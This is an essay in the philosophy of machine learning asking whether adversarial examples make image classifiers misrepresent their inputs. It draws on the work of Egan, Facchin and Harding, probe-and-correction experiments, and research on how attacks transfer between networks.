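Human perception alone determines the correct answer to some questions, such as whether a picture looks cheerful or which digit people would read in a piece of handwriting. A change people can't see can't alter that answer, so a classifier that changes its answer must be wrong about at least one of the two pictures.

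Other categories depend on facts that people may or may not be able to see. Whether an animal is a panda depends on its species, and people's labels are good evidence because pandas are easy to recognise. Whether a scan shows a tumour depends on what is growing in the patient. If a network labels an unaltered scan "tumour", radiologists see no tumour, and a tissue sample then confirms one, the network was right and the radiologists were wrong. The network is useful in such a case because it is sensitive to something the radiologists can't see.

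The network can still be wrong about an *altered* scan. Even if the added pattern normally comes from tumours, this time a computer put it in the file. If the patient is healthy, the label "tumour" is false, whether or not radiologists can see the pattern. A perturbation can also correct a network by luck. If a network misses a real tumour and a tiny change to the file makes it output "tumour", the new label is true of the patient's body, even though it counts as an error by the standard of what radiologists see.

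Some outputs create the facts they appear to report. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) distinguish predictions from decisions. "This digit is a 6" is a prediction that someone can check independently. But when a bank uses a network to decide on loans, an applicant is refused because the network outputs "refused". Browne and Swift write that such decisions have no independent ground truth.

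An output of this kind can still be wrong in the sense of being unfair or contrary to the bank's own policy. Freiesleben describes an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The output "accepted" is a mistake only in relation to what the bank was trying to find out. It isn't a false report, since the bank did accept her.

### The same calculation with and without an error

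Browne and Swift show how little of the idea of error is in the mathematics. They compare adversarial examples with *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what would have changed an automated decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she was refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 she would have got it. To find such an explanation, a program looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces a different decision:

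minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y.

Here y is the original output and y′ is the desired one. The same formula that seems to explain a decision in this case is also used to find adversarial examples, which seem to reveal an inexplicable failure.

The researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations noticed their overlap with adversarial examples and gave two reasons why the two differ. The first was that attackers measure distance badly, spreading tiny changes over many pixels where a good explanation would change only a few things. Browne and Swift answer that an attack can often succeed by changing a single pixel, and that this change explains nothing either. The second reason was that altered pictures are not "possible worlds", unlike a world in which the applicant earns more. But attackers have printed altered pictures and fooled networks with photographs of the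 prints, so such pictures can exist.

Browne and Swift answer that the inputs differ in meaning, since "income" means something to the applicant and the redness of one pixel does not. They suggest that a change to the network's internal units could count as an explanation if we knew what those units stood for. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps is only weakly active. If the unit had been more active, the label would have been "car".

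Freiesleben agrees that the difference has to do with meaning but locates it in the classifier's output. He imagines a classifier that gives the correct label to every input that has one. The formula still works on this classifier. It might start from a picture of a 3 and find a similar-looking 9, which the classifier correctly labels "9". That is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier made no mistake.

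His examples support him over Browne and Swift. The number of pets is a meaningful input, but the applicant still used it to trick the bank. Turning a 3 into a 9 changes only pixels, which are meaningless inputs, but classifying the result as a 9 is not an error. So whether the changed inputs are meaningful doesn't determine whether the result is a harmless counterfactual or an adversarial example. Telling them apart requires comparing the output with a correct answer, which the formula doesn't include.

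Finding counterfactual explanations and finding adversarial examples are formally the same problem, but the methods people use to solve it are not always equivalent. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares popular methods for each and works out the conditions under which they are equivalent. Otherwise the methods can return different answers, although the paper gives limits on how far apart those answers can be.

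### Egan on mathematical content

If the mathematics describes everything the network does and contains no error, we might ask whether "panda" and "gibbon" belong in a scientific account of the network at all. Frances Egan thinks such words have a useful but limited role. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that a theory of a cognitive system identifies the mathematical function the system computes. If a device can add, for example, we map some of its physical states onto the numbers going in and others onto the sums coming out. The states then represent those numbers, which are their *mathematical contents*.

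Her main example is early vision, which computes how fast light intensity changes from point to point in an image. This helps an animal to see edges because, in its normal environment, intensity tends to change sharply at the edges of objects. Egan calls such facts the *ecological component* of the theory. Together with the function computed, they explain how the animal succeeds. A scientist may add that a state of the visual system "represents an edge", but for Egan this is a *gloss*, an informal description that links the theory to the ability we wanted to understand. The gloss also lets us classify the system's responses as accurate or mistaken.

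Scientists choose a gloss to suit their purpose. Egan said the frog's state can mean *fly* to someone studying the frog's place in its environment, *food* to someone studying its survival, and *small dark moving thing* to someone studying how it catches prey.

On Egan's view, GoogLeNet's mathematical contents are the pixel values it receives and the scores it returns. It calculated the scores for both panda pictures correctly from its weights, so nothing went wrong at this level. An engineer who wants a reliable animal-recogniser will use the gloss "gibbon" and call the output a mistake, while a scientist who wants to know what the network responds to will use a gloss about patterns and call it accurate. If Egan is right, the two readings don't conflict, because there is no further fact about what the network really represented.

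One reader objected that scientists can't pick out the relevant facts about the environment without first interpreting what the system is doing. Egan accepted that we use terms of meaning to describe the ability we want to explain, but denied that the explanation must therefore use them too.

Others also question whether mathematics and meaning separate so cleanly. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that computation and content may be more closely linked than Egan allows. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) fully disagrees with her, holding that content has a real explanatory role in some parts of neuroscience.

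In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that mathematical contents are themselves indeterminate. Suppose a device takes two inputs, each either @ or #, and outputs @ only when both inputs are @. If @ stands for "true", the device computes "and". If @ stands for "false", it computes "or". Similarly, a device that adds whole numbers from 1 to 9 could also be computing a function on American presidents, in which Jackson (the 7th) and Harrison (the 9th) give Lincoln (the 16th). Nothing in either device determines which function it computes. If he is right, a classifier's score of 99.3% is a number, and a degree of confidence, only because we interpret it that way.

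### Facchin's argument from adversarial examples

Facchin also uses adversarial examples to argue that Egan's two ingredients, the function and the ecological component, sometimes fail to explain what a system does.

1. If mathematical contents explain a system's failures, they must vary with the pattern of those failures. When someone's hand overshoots a cup because her brain miscalculated the distance, a bigger miscalculation should produce a bigger overshoot.
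2. Adversarial errors have a pattern. An altered picture that fools one classifier is likely to fool another in the same way.
3. Classifiers that make the same error have different mathematical contents. Even two classifiers with the same design and the same training data end up with different weights.
4. Mathematical contents therefore don't vary with the pattern of errors, and can't explain it.
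5. The explanations that researchers do offer refer to things in the world. Ilyas and colleagues appeal to features of objects, and Zhou and Firestone appeal to looking like an object. Content about the world is therefore doing explanatory work, and is more than a gloss.

Facchin also notes that adversarial examples surprised researchers, even though they knew what kind of function their networks computed. This adds little to the argument, because people can know a formula without noticing what follows from it. Goodfellow and his co-authors later derived an attack from the same mathematics.

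He also considers whether the ecological component could explain the errors, but doubts it, because a classifier's only contact with the world is its input data, and errors transfer even between networks with different training sets. But in the 2013 experiments, the different training sets were two halves of the same collection, so both networks learned from the same kind of picture and their environment hadn't really changed. Ilyas and colleagues' account is ecological in Egan's sense, since it depends on which patterns go with which labels in ordinary photographs.

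### Do networks that share errors share structure?

The claim that classifiers with the same errors have different mathematical contents is the most directly testable. Two networks with different weights can still have something relevant in common. For example, one network might multiply its input x by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by 3 and then by 2. Their weights and intermediate values differ, but both compute 6x. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount, so a change that fools one network will fool the other.

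*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves a general version of this point. It considers two networks that compute the same function but whose internal representations differ by a reversible linear transformation. Every attack on the input transfers perfectly between them, but an attack on the internal representation usually doesn't. In the small example, adding 1 to the intermediate value raises one network's output by 3 and the other's by 2. On Egan's account, a system's mathematical contents are the inputs and outputs of the function it computes, so these two networks have the same contents despite their different weights.

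Real networks don't compute exactly the same function, so the question is whether they are similar in the respects that matter. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) found that the gradients that cause errors in one network tend to point the same way as those that cause errors in another. When networks were trained with an objective that mixed the classes together internally, the gradients no longer lined up and examples that transferred were harder to find. The comparison relied on a two-dimensional picture of data with many more dimensions, which can distort distances. But it fits what Stevinson and colleagues found in toy models, where far more attacks transferred between networks that arranged their features similarly. In these cases, shared errors vary with shared mathematical structure.

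*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) attributes transfer entirely to the boundaries between the classifiers' labels. It describes an earlier study that made two networks' boundaries more alike and found that more examples transferred. Explaining a single shared error by the boundaries comes close to restating it, because two networks that both mislabel a picture must both have it on the wrong side of a boundary. The similarity of the networks' gradients is more informative, since researchers can measure it before they know which examples will transfer.

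The paper also casts doubt on how regular the pattern is. An altered picture can make a second network give a wrong label without making it give the *same* wrong label, and researchers have measured different success rates for the two outcomes. The rate can also change when the two networks swap roles or the test pictures change. Facchin's claim that one altered picture is likely to fool different classifiers "in the exact same way" is therefore too strong as a general description.

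Other results favour him. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compared several networks that had the same design but different random starting weights, by checking which pictures each network treated as alike at each stage. With ordinary pictures, the networks were fairly similar at every stage. With pictures altered to fool one of them, the others made errors too, but their internal activity differed. The paper concludes that the altered pictures don't fool the other networks by activating the same features in them.

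This difference can't come just from the networks storing the same information in different units, because the experiment compared which pictures each network treats as similar, not which units respond. It is evidence that networks can make the same error through different internal processing. But the experiment covered only a few networks on one dataset. It also compared their internal stages, so it doesn't show that the networks mapped pictures to labels differently near the pictures that fooled them.

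Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a link across a much larger set of image classifiers. The average similarity between two networks was 0.45 (range 0.32 to 0.57), where 1 means identical. A statistical model predicted, with over 90% accuracy, how often some types of attack would transfer. But the results varied between subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel are cautious about generalising them. At most, this is weak evidence against Facchin's view that there is no correlation.

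On balance, networks that share errors often share relevant structure, though that structure may be in how their outputs change with the input rather than in their internal activity. Facchin's argument from transfer therefore doesn't show that mathematical contents can't explain adversarial errors.

His better argument appears only in a footnote. Suppose someone fails to grasp a cup, and a scientist explains that her brain miscalculated the square root of 75. This doesn't explain her failure unless the 75 is an estimate of something relevant, such as the distance to the cup. GoogLeNet's case is harder still for Egan, because she often explains failure as a miscalculation, and GoogLeNet didn't miscalculate anything. We can use the numbers to explain why the score for "gibbon" rose, but we have to mention the panda to explain why that was a failure.

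Egan can accept this and say that the panda is part of our description of what needs explaining. We wanted a system that recognises animals, and the function this one computes, together with facts about its environment, explains why it didn't. That reply is enough if "gibbon" has only the meaning people give it, but it wouldn't be if some state inside the network already stood for gibbons and influenced the output for that reason.

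## How to test for misrepresentation inside the network

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong type of blood. The laboratory report may have been wrong, or the nurse may have misread a correct report. Correcting the report would have prevented the mistake only in the first case.

A classifier can produce a wrong label in two ways. An internal state may misrepresent the input and later layers may use it as they normally would, or the internal states may be accurate and later layers may use them badly. Researchers can't tell which happened from the label alone, but they can investigate further by recording and changing the activity inside the network.

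### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that many philosophers accept into experiments on neural networks. She writes about language models but intends her arguments to cover many kinds of network. Her set-up cuts a network in two. The upstream part turns an input s into a list of activation values, h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into the output. She proposes three criteria for saying that the activity at the cut represents a property Z, such as whether an animal is striped:

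1. Information: the activity carries information about Z.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about Z for some input.

Researchers test whether a network's activity carries information about Z by training a probe, a small model that predicts Z from that activity. If the probe predicts Z well for inputs it was not trained on, the activity carries information about Z. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure the network without changing it. In that paper, probes for an object's class were more accurate at deeper layers.

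A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers test for use by removing the information. They change the activity until the probes' readings of Z become less certain, while keeping probe readings for other properties roughly the same. Harding calls this an *ablate* intervention. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way related to Z. Suppose a language model, choosing a verb to continue "the man with the children", gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but not in a way related to singular and plural.

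Researchers can also change the information instead of removing it, by altering the network's activity until the probes give a chosen answer. Harding calls this a *modify* intervention, or a *correct* intervention if the chosen answer is the true one. The state h(s) misrepresents Z if correcting it improves the output, again in a way related to Z. For example, she imagines that the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the activity until the probes output "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

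### A plain horse labelled "zebra"

In this invented example, a network labels photographs "horse" or "zebra", and researchers have trained a probe to detect stripes from the activity halfway through the network. The probe typically gives stripes a probability of 0.95 for zebras and 0.03 for plain horses. An attacker perturbs a photograph of a plain brown horse, and the network labels it "zebra".

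Suppose the probe reads 0.95 for the perturbed horse. The researchers shift the network's activity until the probe reads 0.03, and check that the readings of the probes for legs, mane and background barely change. If the label returns to "horse", the internal state was wrong and caused the wrong label.

Harding measures a correction by how much closer it brings the probe to the truth. Let p be the true answer and g(h) the probabilities that the probe gives. The correction must reduce the divergence D(p ‖ g(h)), which for a definite yes-or-no answer is

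−log₂(the probability that the probe gives to the true answer).

The true answer here is "not striped". The probe gives it a probability of 0.05 before the correction, a divergence of about 4.3 bits, and 0.97 afterward, a divergence of about 0.04 bits. An ablation would raise the probability only to about 0.5, because it is meant to make the probe uncertain rather than correct.

Now suppose the probe reads 0.03 for the perturbed horse and the label is still "zebra". There is no false reading to correct, so as far as stripes are concerned, the fault lies downstream. The network might still be wrong about something else at the same stage, such as whether the horse has a zebra's short, upright mane. The researchers would have to test other relevant properties before concluding that the whole fault lies downstream.

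The probe might also read 0.95, but correcting that value might leave the label at "zebra". In that case, the reading was false but doesn't explain the label. The downstream part of the network may ignore stripes, or read them in a way the probe missed.

A property such as "striped" makes a better test than the label "zebra" because the network could get the stripes right and still give the wrong label. A probe for "zebra" just before the final step would almost duplicate the network's output, so correcting its reading would restore the right label nearly automatically, and we would learn little about why the network went wrong.

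Even a successful correction would not persuade everyone that the network had misrepresented its input. Harding notes that some proponents of teleosemantics, including those who follow Neander's early work, usually deny that a state is false when the system is working properly in an uncooperative environment. An attacker creates such an environment without breaking anything in the network. These philosophers could accept the experimental result and still say that the state correctly represented what it was supposed to respond to.

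### Following adversarial images through the layers

One attack produces errors that we can't blame on the downstream part. Wiyatno and colleagues describe it in their review and credit it to Sabour and colleagues. Most attacks search for an image that gives the wrong output. This one starts with a photograph x, a second photograph x_t of a different kind of object, and a chosen layer l. It then searches for an image x′ that makes

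the distance between f_l(x′) and f_l(x_t)

as small as possible, where f_l is the activity at layer l and no pixel of x′ may differ from x by more than a fixed cap. The result looks like the first photograph but has internal activity like the second's. When Sabour and colleagues converted that activity back into pictures, the pictures resembled the second photograph.

If a perturbed picture of a horse produced exactly the same activity at some layer as a picture of a real zebra, every probe at that layer would give the same output for both. Later layers that receive only this activity would also treat the two pictures alike. So if the activity represents stripes for the zebra, it also represents stripes for the horse, and that representation is false. Someone who holds the sensitivity reading can reply that the activity never represented stripes, only whatever the two pictures have in common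 for this network.

Standard attacks are designed to change the output, and they seem to do most of their damage late in the network. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) trained a probe for the object's class at each layer of ResNet152, an image classifier adapted to CIFAR-10. Attacks on the whole classifier, capped at 8/255, mainly misled the probes in the late layers. The earlier layers therefore still carried information about the correct class when the final label was wrong. The network may have represented the image correctly and then misused that information, or its late layers may have misrepresented the image. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to probe for simpler properties than class, both before and after the point where the error arises.

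The same paper also aimed attacks at particular layers. Attacks on early layers caused false readings in the early probes but not in the middle and late ones. A probe can therefore give a false reading while the rest of the network is barely affected. On Harding's test, such a reading would not count as misrepresentation, because correcting it would hardly improve the output.

Two other papers measured how far a perturbation moves the activity at each layer, which may help researchers decide where to test. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) found that adversarial perturbations grew faster than random ones of the same size as they passed through the network. In the network's third stage, the random ones shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end, where they lined up closely with the direction that the stage's last unit amplifies most. *A Few Large Shifts*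 (2025) compared attacks with harmless changes to the same images and found that the effect of an attack can be concentrated at a few steps between layers instead of building up evenly. If the activity for a perturbed horse image jumped at one such step, researchers could probe for stripes just before and just after it. The size of the jump alone wouldn't show whether any state had become false.

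*Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) uses a method like Harding's correction in reverse. It starts with a network's activity for an unaltered picture and swaps in values from the adversarial version, one or more *channels* at a time. A channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture. The change in the output shows how much of the attack works through those channels. Unlike a probe alone, this method provides evidence about causes, but it doesn't show what the channels represent. Researchers could combine the two methods by finding the channels that most affect the output, probing them for a property such as stripes, and correcting that property.

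### Learned feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder, or learned feature dictionary, finds candidate features without researchers having to choose a property in advance, as they must with a probe. It is a second network trained to reconstruct each list of activation values by combining a few entries from a much longer list. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one recognisable feature.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trains dictionaries on the second-to-last layer of vision transformers to study how adversarial training changes their features. This layer is late in the network, where standard attacks had the largest effect in the ResNet152 experiment. The paper also compares how widely the network's attention spreads over an image before and after a perturbation.

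Using a dictionary, Gorton and Lewis found that their strongest attack almost tripled the number of active features in ResNet18. This count shows that the attack activates previously inactive features, but not that any of them misrepresents the picture. To show that, we would have to know what a feature stands for and check that the picture lacks it. If researchers name a feature after the photographs that activate it most, they also have to assume that the name still fits when an attacker activates it.

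The dictionary may also leave out part of the activity. Stevinson and colleagues point out that dictionaries and probes both introduce approximation errors. They avoided these errors by reading each class's direction from the weights of the network's final step. This works for classes such as "horse" and "zebra" but not for "striped", because the final step has no set of weights for it.

### What a probe cannot show

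A probe is itself a classifier, so an attack may fool the probe without affecting what the rest of the network reads. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for ways the downstream part of the network might read the activity, and requires a correction to work for every plausible stand-in. Nobody can train every such probe, so she suggests training several and treating them as a sample. She also describes blanking out random parts of the activity while the probe is learning, which makes it more likely to find information that the network stores in more than one place.

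A negative probe result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers mostly use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the network's activity. If the network stores information about stripes in a more complicated way, a linear probe could miss it, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the error to the part of the network downstream of the probe.

It is also hard to correct one property without changing others. Harding asks researchers to check the other properties with further probes, but they can only check the ones they think of, and she expects some relevant properties to be quite "alien". Non-robust features are an example. Suppose that correcting the reading for "striped" also removed the trace of a texture that people have no name for. The label would return to "horse", and the researchers would conclude that the network had been wrong about stripes, although the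 texture had caused the wrong label. Harding recommends making the smallest change that works and comparing its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. These precautions make this mistake less likely but don't rule it out.

The most serious limit is the disjunction problem. Let Z be "striped" and let Z* be "striped or carrying the attacker's pattern". If no ordinary horse photograph contains that pattern strongly enough to matter, Z and Z* have the same correct answer for every photograph in the probe's training set, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Removing the information would have the same effect under either description, so the first two criteria don't distinguish them. But the perturbed horse isn't striped and does carry the pattern, so "yes" is false if the state represents Z and true if it represents Z*. Harding's correction therefore requires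 first choosing between Z and Z*.

### A wrong activation or a mixed meaning

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve, argues that the difficulty of telling an error from a mixed meaning affects most research on what happens inside networks. Researchers often look for an activation that occurs when, and only when, the input shows a particular thing, such as a horse. If the activation they find also occurs for some cows at night, correlations can't show whether it means "horse or cow at night" or means "horse" and is sometimes wrong.

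Steve proposes the teleosemantic remedy, which John translates into advice that researchers should find out what training optimised an activation for, as well as what the activation does now. John is not sure this is the right solution, but thinks it at least addresses the problem.

A reader of the dialogue rejected that remedy and proposed instead that an activation is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and thinks "horse". If they confidently expect a torch to reveal a horse, they are wrong. If they expect brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, they may have meant "horse or cow at night". This test is useful for people and for systems that predict what comes next, but it is harder to apply to an image classifier, which gives one label and doesn't predict what a second look would show. A model that also describes pictures would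 offer more to check. If it reported black and white stripes on the brown horse, that would be some reason to think that its internal state was about stripes and not about the attacker's pattern.

### Networks that nearly carry out an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) approach the same problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by asking what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. They illustrate their answer with a task that psychologists use to study children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The correct answer is "yes" for two squares and two smiling faces, and also for a square with a circle and a smile with a frown.

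A simple algorithm for this checks whether the first two objects are the same (B₁), whether the second two are the same (B₂), and then whether B₁ and B₂ agree. A network carries out this algorithm if some part of its activity corresponds to each step and changing that part has the same effect as changing the step's result. Suppose both pairs match and researchers set B₂ to "different". The algorithm's answer changes from "yes" to "no", so making the corresponding change in the network's activity should change its answer too.

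In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units do the work of B₁. For inputs x₁ and x₂, they compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Both are zero if the inputs are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. Trained networks are less tidy. In earlier work on one that had learned the task, researchers found the algorithm only when they looked at combinations of units instead of individual units.

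Suppose a network fits the algorithm almost perfectly, but two different objects put it into the state it normally enters for matching ones, and it gives the wrong answer. If we judge the network by that algorithm, we would naturally say the state misrepresents the objects as the same. But another algorithm, which makes an exception for this one pair, describes the network perfectly, and by that standard the network made no error.

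A small variation on the hand-built network shows how reasonable the second description can look. If its two units ignored any difference smaller than 0.1, the network would treat inputs of 1 and 1.05 as the same. Its state would be false if its job were to check whether two inputs are equal, but true if its job were to check whether they are within 0.1 of each other, even though the units would do the same thing in both cases.

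Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if we can sometimes prefer a less accurate description of a network to a more accurate one. They suggest we might do so because the less accurate description is simpler, because it leads to better predictions, or because a larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

A close fit to the network doesn't by itself make a description good. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under fairly weak conditions, a network that solves a task carries out *every* algorithm for that task, if we may match the algorithm's steps to the network's activity in any way we like, however contrived. They accept this result but say that most of these algorithms explain little. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child compares the pairs the way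 the algorithm does, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces.

We can use this to compare the two descriptions of the perturbed horse. "The network checks for stripes" is simple but gives the wrong prediction for adversarial images. "The network checks for stripes or a certain pattern" is better if the pattern also helps to predict the network's labels for new photographs. Standard perturbations often contain such patterns, so for them the second description may be worth the extra complexity, which favours the sensitivity reading. Nakkiran's perturbations worked on one network and had no pattern that helped with ordinary photographs. Covering them would probably require a list of exceptions for that network alone, so the simpler description, which counts them as errors, looks better.

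### Whether representation requires possible error

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a definition of representation need not mention error. Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

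Harding included misrepresentation partly because it helps to explain failure. Yetman replies that a map's accuracy can't explain success or failure on its own, because the result also depends on how someone uses the map. In Yetman's example, one person has an accurate map of Toronto but lines up the compass the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. Another has a map that is accurate only for the highways, but drives only on highways and always arrives. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue.

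Harding has a good answer to the first map. Her criterion requires only that a state be *able* to misrepresent, not that every failure come from a false state. The first version of her paper was open to Yetman's objection because she wrote there that "it is precisely misrepresentation" that explains a failure. In a later version, she calls misrepresentation one source of failure. Her test also gives the right result for this map. Nothing on the map needs correcting, so the fault must lie in how its owner reads it.

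Harding's test has more trouble with the second map, which is wrong about the side streets. Correcting them wouldn't help a driver who never uses them, so by her test the map doesn't misrepresent them for the task of driving on highways. Most people would say the map is wrong about the side streets whatever it's used for. This objection is part of Yetman's broader complaint that Harding ties representation to a particular task, although a map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Harding does this on purpose, to avoid having to settle what gives a network's states their meaning.

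Dropping the criterion would not end the dispute about adversarial examples, because Yetman's maps can still be wrong, and we would still need to know whether a state that reads "striped" is wrong about the horse. It is also unclear whether classifiers meet one of Yetman's conditions for representation, which is that behaviour be robust, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it. Classifiers cope well with random noise and new views of an object, but not with adversarial perturbations. Failing this condition wouldn't prove that they represent nothing, because Yetman doesn't claim that the conditions are necessary.

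### Whether the states represent anything in particular

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state that affects behaviour or helps a system reach a goal. Duede thinks networks trivially have these. In the relational sense, a model represents something by corresponding to it, as a scale model corresponds to a bridge. Duede accepts that a whole network represents its subject in this sense, because its inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but doubts that anyone has good evidence that the units and layers in between stand for particular aspects of the subject.

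Heat maps highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. Some people offer them as evidence that networks build labels from meaningful parts, since a heat map for a picture of an eagle might highlight the beak, the eyes and the white head. Duede objects that such a heat map is compatible with many other explanations. In other cases networks have relied on the blurred backgrounds that are common in wildlife photographs, and units that stay inactive may matter as much as active ones. Duede also counts adversarial examples as strong evidence against the claim that networks build labels from meaningful parts, because the wrong labels are so absurd and the networks give them with such high confidence.

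The objection to heat maps is convincing, but the argument from adversarial examples is weaker. If a network infers "zebra" from "horse-shaped" and "striped", a perturbation that switched on its state for "striped" would make it confidently label a brown horse "zebra". A network with no state for stripes could give the same label, so we have to look inside to tell the two networks apart.

Harding's interventions are better evidence than heat maps because they change a state and measure what follows. They show most directly that the state has a certain function, which Duede already grants. To answer Duede's doubt, researchers would need to correct the network's states for many properties, such as stripes, hooves and manes, one at a time, and find that each correction changes the output as that property should. The network's parts would then correspond to parts of the animal, and a state for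 stripes that occurred when the network was shown a plain horse would be a good candidate for a misrepresentation.
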